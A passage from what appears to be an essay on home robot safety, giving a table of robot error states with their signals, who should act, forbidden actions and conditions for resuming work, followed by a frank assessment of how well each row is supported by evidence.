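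| The hand has a new part | "Not yet tested" in the app | A technician | Unsupervised chores | The hand reaches marked points accurately, then passes the force test |
| The software has changed | New version number, with chores marked "unchecked" | The owner, while watching; the maker may restore the old version | Unsupervised work with glass | The robot repeats the owner's riskiest chores without help |
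| The remote operator has lost the connection | Tone and a change of light | The robot: set the object down, then stand still | The policy taking over without a signal | The operator has live video again, and a person in the room agrees to continue |
| The robot is lying on the floor | Buzzer and red light | A person nearby may press stop; a technician does the rest | Holding its limbs, or restarting it on the floor | An inspection, then a supported start and a short walk |

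No one has tested this table as a whole, and most of it is engineering judgement. The row for the glass on the shelf has the best support. The Epi players readily moved misplaced objects, and most people Lee and colleagues interviewed about safety wanted the robot to stop and involve them. The row for the robot on the floor is based on the Beijing malfunction, where engineers had to reach in among thrashing limbs, but one incident can't show that the proposed procedure is the best.

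For the slipping glass, simulations show that a robot can sometimes rescue a failing attempt if it acts before the recoverability horizon, but not that tightening its fingers would save the glass. The rows for new parts and new software are based on tests in which policies failed after changes to the scene or the arm's starting pose, not after repairs or updates. 1X's own wear figures support the row for the worn tendon, but the force test in that row is a proposal, as is the whole row for the lost connection.

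A maker could test the column of forbidden actions fairly cheaply by staging each error state in front of people who read the table once, a month earlier, and counting how many still reach for the robot's hand.
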